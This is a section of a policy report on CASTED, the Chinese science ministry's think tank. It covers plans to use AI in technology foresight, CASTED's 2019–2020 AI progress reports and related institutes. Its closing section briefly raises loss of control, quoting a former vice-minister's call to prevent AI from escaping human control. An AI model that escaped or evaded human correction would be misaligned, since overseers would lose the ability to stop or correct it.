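### What the forecasters want from AI

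In 2022 Yuan listed using AI among the things Chinese foresight still had to do, which suggests that AI played no large part in the sixth round. Yuan's 2025 talk was entirely about using AI. Yuan argues for it on the grounds that the traditional method is slow, scatters information among departments and experts, handles large amounts of data poorly, and depends on personal opinion.

The AI tools would be used mainly before the experts are consulted. They would help define the subject and limits of the search, then scan large collections of data for early signs of new topics. Yuan recommends building a new knowledge graph (a map of how technologies, papers and patents are connected) for each exercise, so that the search doesn't just follow the categories of the last one. This precaution is sensible because fields have carried over from round to round.

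The experts would still judge the candidates because, Yuan argues, they understand how a technology works and what practical problems it has to solve. But Yuan also wants AI to help choose between technical routes by simulating what each would cost and yield, and this already involves a judgement about which technology deserves support. Yuan's example is the "mixture of experts" design for AI models, in which only part of the model works on any one input, so each answer takes less computation.

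Yuan names three problems with the tools. First, the data are often too scarce or too poor in quality, and adding more data also adds noise that hides useful signals. Second, even the scientists may be unable to explain how a system reached its result, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for a decision based on it. Third, the systems are expensive to develop and run, and they require people who understand both the algorithms and forecasting.

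The data problem seems the most serious of the three for this purpose. Papers and patents record what researchers have already taken up, so a system that learns from them will find a growing topic more easily than a topic that does not yet exist. The objection about explanation is fair, but it also applies to the fifth round, where outsiders cannot trace how CASTED's experts made their final choice. A survey with tens of thousands of responses is expensive too. In the talk, Yuan reports no trial in which AI tools and an expert panel assessed the same technologies, and no attempt to see whether the tools would have improved an earlier round.

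The Chinese Academy of Engineering has gone further in public. For its study to 2040, it built what Zhou and colleagues call an intelligent support system and used it in a process centred on experts and supported by data. This is close to the process Yuan recommends.

CASTED has also looked abroad for ideas. The University of Manchester's *Foresight 3.0 China-UK* describes an exchange in which a CASTED delegation visited Britain in September 2024 and Joe Ravetz of Manchester took part in a return programme in Beijing in November 2025. One aim was to learn how AI tools could improve a group's judgement. The British side also wants foresight to involve a much wider public than experts and officials. CASTED's surveys belong to the oldest type in Manchester's classification, in which an expert elite works within a programme directed from above. Yuan's plan would give the experts better tools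 but would not change who takes part.

### Was there a seventh round?

A round for the 2026 to 2030 plan would have had to take place between about 2023 and 2025, but no public source mentions one. Such a round should have been complete or nearly so when Yuan spoke in November 2025, yet Yuan described the method in general terms and did not refer to a current survey.

The foreign trend reports on Yuan's slides are the one faint sign of activity. They date from 2019 to 2022, and most came out after 2020, too late for the sixth round if it ended on time. CASTED may have gathered them to prepare a new survey, or Yuan may have collected them for talks.

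As of late 2026, it is unclear whether MOST held a seventh round. The absence of any mention does not prove that it didn't, because the sixth round also left few public traces. A gap would have precedent, since there was no national round for the eighth or twelfth plan. The 2023 reorganisation could also have interrupted the series by moving decisions on priorities to the Party commission, which may prefer confidential advice to a large survey. The Academy of Engineering's study to 2040, which produced a list of 110 core technologies, belongs to a separate series and is not the ministry's seventh round.

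## CASTED's research on AI policy

Outside the foresight rounds, the only AI study that can be attributed to CASTED with confidence is a national progress report from October 2020, which it compiled with other institutions. A similar report came out in 2019 under the name of an AI research centre founded by MOST, but CASTED's role in it is unclear. Both reports consist mostly of counts of papers, patents, companies and university courses.

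### The 2020 report on AI development

*China's New Generation of AI Development Report 2020* appeared on 22 October 2020 at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, an annual event in Shanghai. Its title echoes the State Council's 2017 AI plan. According to Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020), researchers from more than ten organisations compiled the report, which covered the implementation of China's AI programme as well as challenges and trends. CASTED is the only compiler that Xinhua names, which may mean it led the work, but Xinhua does not explain who wrote which part.

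The compilers counted 28,700 Chinese papers on AI in 2019, up 12.4 percent from 2018, and over 30,000 patent filings, up 52.4 percent. The growth in filings is limited evidence of invention, because a filing is only an application, which the patent office can refuse.

On quality, the compilers found that China had produced 21 of the world's 100 most cited AI papers of the previous five years, the second-highest number of any country. They also found that 83 percent of China's AI companies were in the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao bay. Guangdong province and Beijing had the most patent filings, according to Synced's *AI Patent Application Exceeds 30,000 and 180 Universities Add AI Majors* (2020).

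Unlike the Delphi surveys, these counts don't rest on experts' opinions, but they depend heavily on how the compilers defined an AI paper or an AI company, and neither news account gives those definitions.

Neither account mentions recommendations, and no known policy can be traced to the report. Since it reviewed a programme the government had already adopted, it was probably more useful for checking progress than for setting a new direction.

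### The 2019 report and the ministry's AI centre

The earlier report came out at the same forum on 24 May 2019. Xing (2019), in *Experts say more work needed on AI*, credits it to the Research Center for AI Development, which MOST had established the year before. The shared subject and forum suggest that it was an earlier edition of the same series. Xing does not mention CASTED, but it may well have contributed, since both bodies were under MOST.

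The researchers counted more than 300,000 AI papers published worldwide from 2013 to 2018. Chinese researchers wrote around 74,000 of them, just under a quarter, and Americans wrote 52,000. The United States led in citations, patents, and the size of its companies and funds. They also found that China lacked basic theoretical research.

The citation figures in the 2020 report are somewhat more favourable to China. If China wrote about a quarter of all AI papers and 21 of the 100 most cited, its share of the most cited papers was only slightly below its share of the total. The comparison is rough, because the two reports cover different years and a hundred papers is a small sample. It also leaves out money and company size, where the 2019 report found a clear American lead.

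The 2019 report identified poor cooperation between universities and industry as the main weakness, an area in which Israel and the United States did better. Li Xiuquan, the centre's deputy director, told Xing that Chinese AI research was "largely limited within universities", so few results became commercial products. Wang Yingchun, who headed a science and technology research centre in Shanghai, was more positive, saying that teams from the city's universities often started businesses in nearby Suzhou. The two views are compatible, since Shanghai and its neighbours are among the richest parts of the country and universities there are a poor guide to the average one.

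Li Xiuquan also said that the link between China and the United States was the strongest in the world's AI research network. The report counted 12 countries that had announced national AI strategies in 2018 and another 11 that were preparing them.

AI teaching was already expanding when the report came out. The researchers counted more than 30 universities with schools of AI and 75 with majors in AI or in AI combined with another subject. The 2020 report found that 180 universities had added undergraduate AI majors in 2019 and 11 had set up new AI colleges or institutes. Neither account connects this growth with the 2019 findings. More graduates alone would do little to fix the weak links with industry.

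### Reports by similarly named bodies

Several other Chinese institutes publish on AI under names that are easy to confuse with CASTED's, and some of their work is more recent.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiles a global AI innovation index with Peking University. They presented the 2026 edition in Shanghai that July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026). They identified energy supply as a new factor in AI development and found that the industry was moving from general-purpose models to specialised uses, and from training models to running them.

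The China Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, a body linked to Nankai University in Tianjin, publishes a separate series whose title is the closest to that of the series CASTED contributed to. The institute released *China's New Generation AI Technology Industry Development Report 2021* in May 2021, the fourth year in a row it had published such a report, according to Nankai University's *The China Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies Released Two* (2021). The institute's series therefore began in 2018.

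The Institutes of Science and Development, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own advisory body, held a conference on "AI-driven policy research" in Beijing in November 2026 with the Chinese Academy of Engineering's strategy centre. Zhang Nan (2026) reports in *第七届智库科学与工程国际研讨会举行* that nearly a thousand people attended. Pan Jiaofeng, the institutes' president, gave the main talk, on how AI is changing public policy research and on plans for an international research programme. AI-driven policy research is close to what Yuan wants for CASTED's foresight, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences is promoting it on a much larger scale.

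### Loss of control and other severe risks

None of CASTED's documented work on AI addresses catastrophic risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest item in Synced's summary of the 2020 report is "neural network interpretation," which is listed among China's achievements. Interpretation research tries to explain how a model reaches its results, which can help people check whether a system is safe. But the compilers listed it as a scientific success, and the summary does not connect it with severe risks.

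Earlier, in June 2019, an expert group on the ministry's side published principles for "responsible" AI, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) provides in English. The group wanted AI to be safe and its development to be better coordinated with its governance. The principles are the group's position, not a finding by CASTED's researchers.

*AI Governance in 2019*, an essay collection from the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, gathered the opinions of 50 experts from China and abroad, including Li Xiuquan. SHINE's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI* lists the main concerns of AI governance at that stage as globalisation, securitisation, operationalisation, marketisation and institutionalisation. That list is the institute's summary of the whole field, so it does not show what Li thought about severe risks.

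Li Meng, who chaired the launch meeting of the sixth foresight as vice-minister, made the most direct statement on loss of control. By March 2026 Li had left the ministry and headed a society for sustainable development. At a forum in Beijing that month, Li argued that humans must define the future of AI and firmly prevent it from developing the ability to escape human control. The summary in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理：挑战与合作专题研讨会* (2026) adds that this would take international cooperation and "agile governance", roughly rules that can change as quickly as the technology.

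Most of Li Meng's proposals were about the economy and society. Li Meng wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy, create jobs as well as replace them, use less energy, and benefit the whole world instead of one country or company. Li Meng also wanted people to move from anxiety about artificial general intelligence to evolving together with machines. These were a former official's own views, and nothing connects them with research at CASTED.

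By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI more concretely, even as it invested heavily in the technology and promoted its use. CASTED, which advises the science ministry, would have good reason to study these risks. It may have done so in internal papers, since much of its advice never becomes public, but it has no known public position on them.
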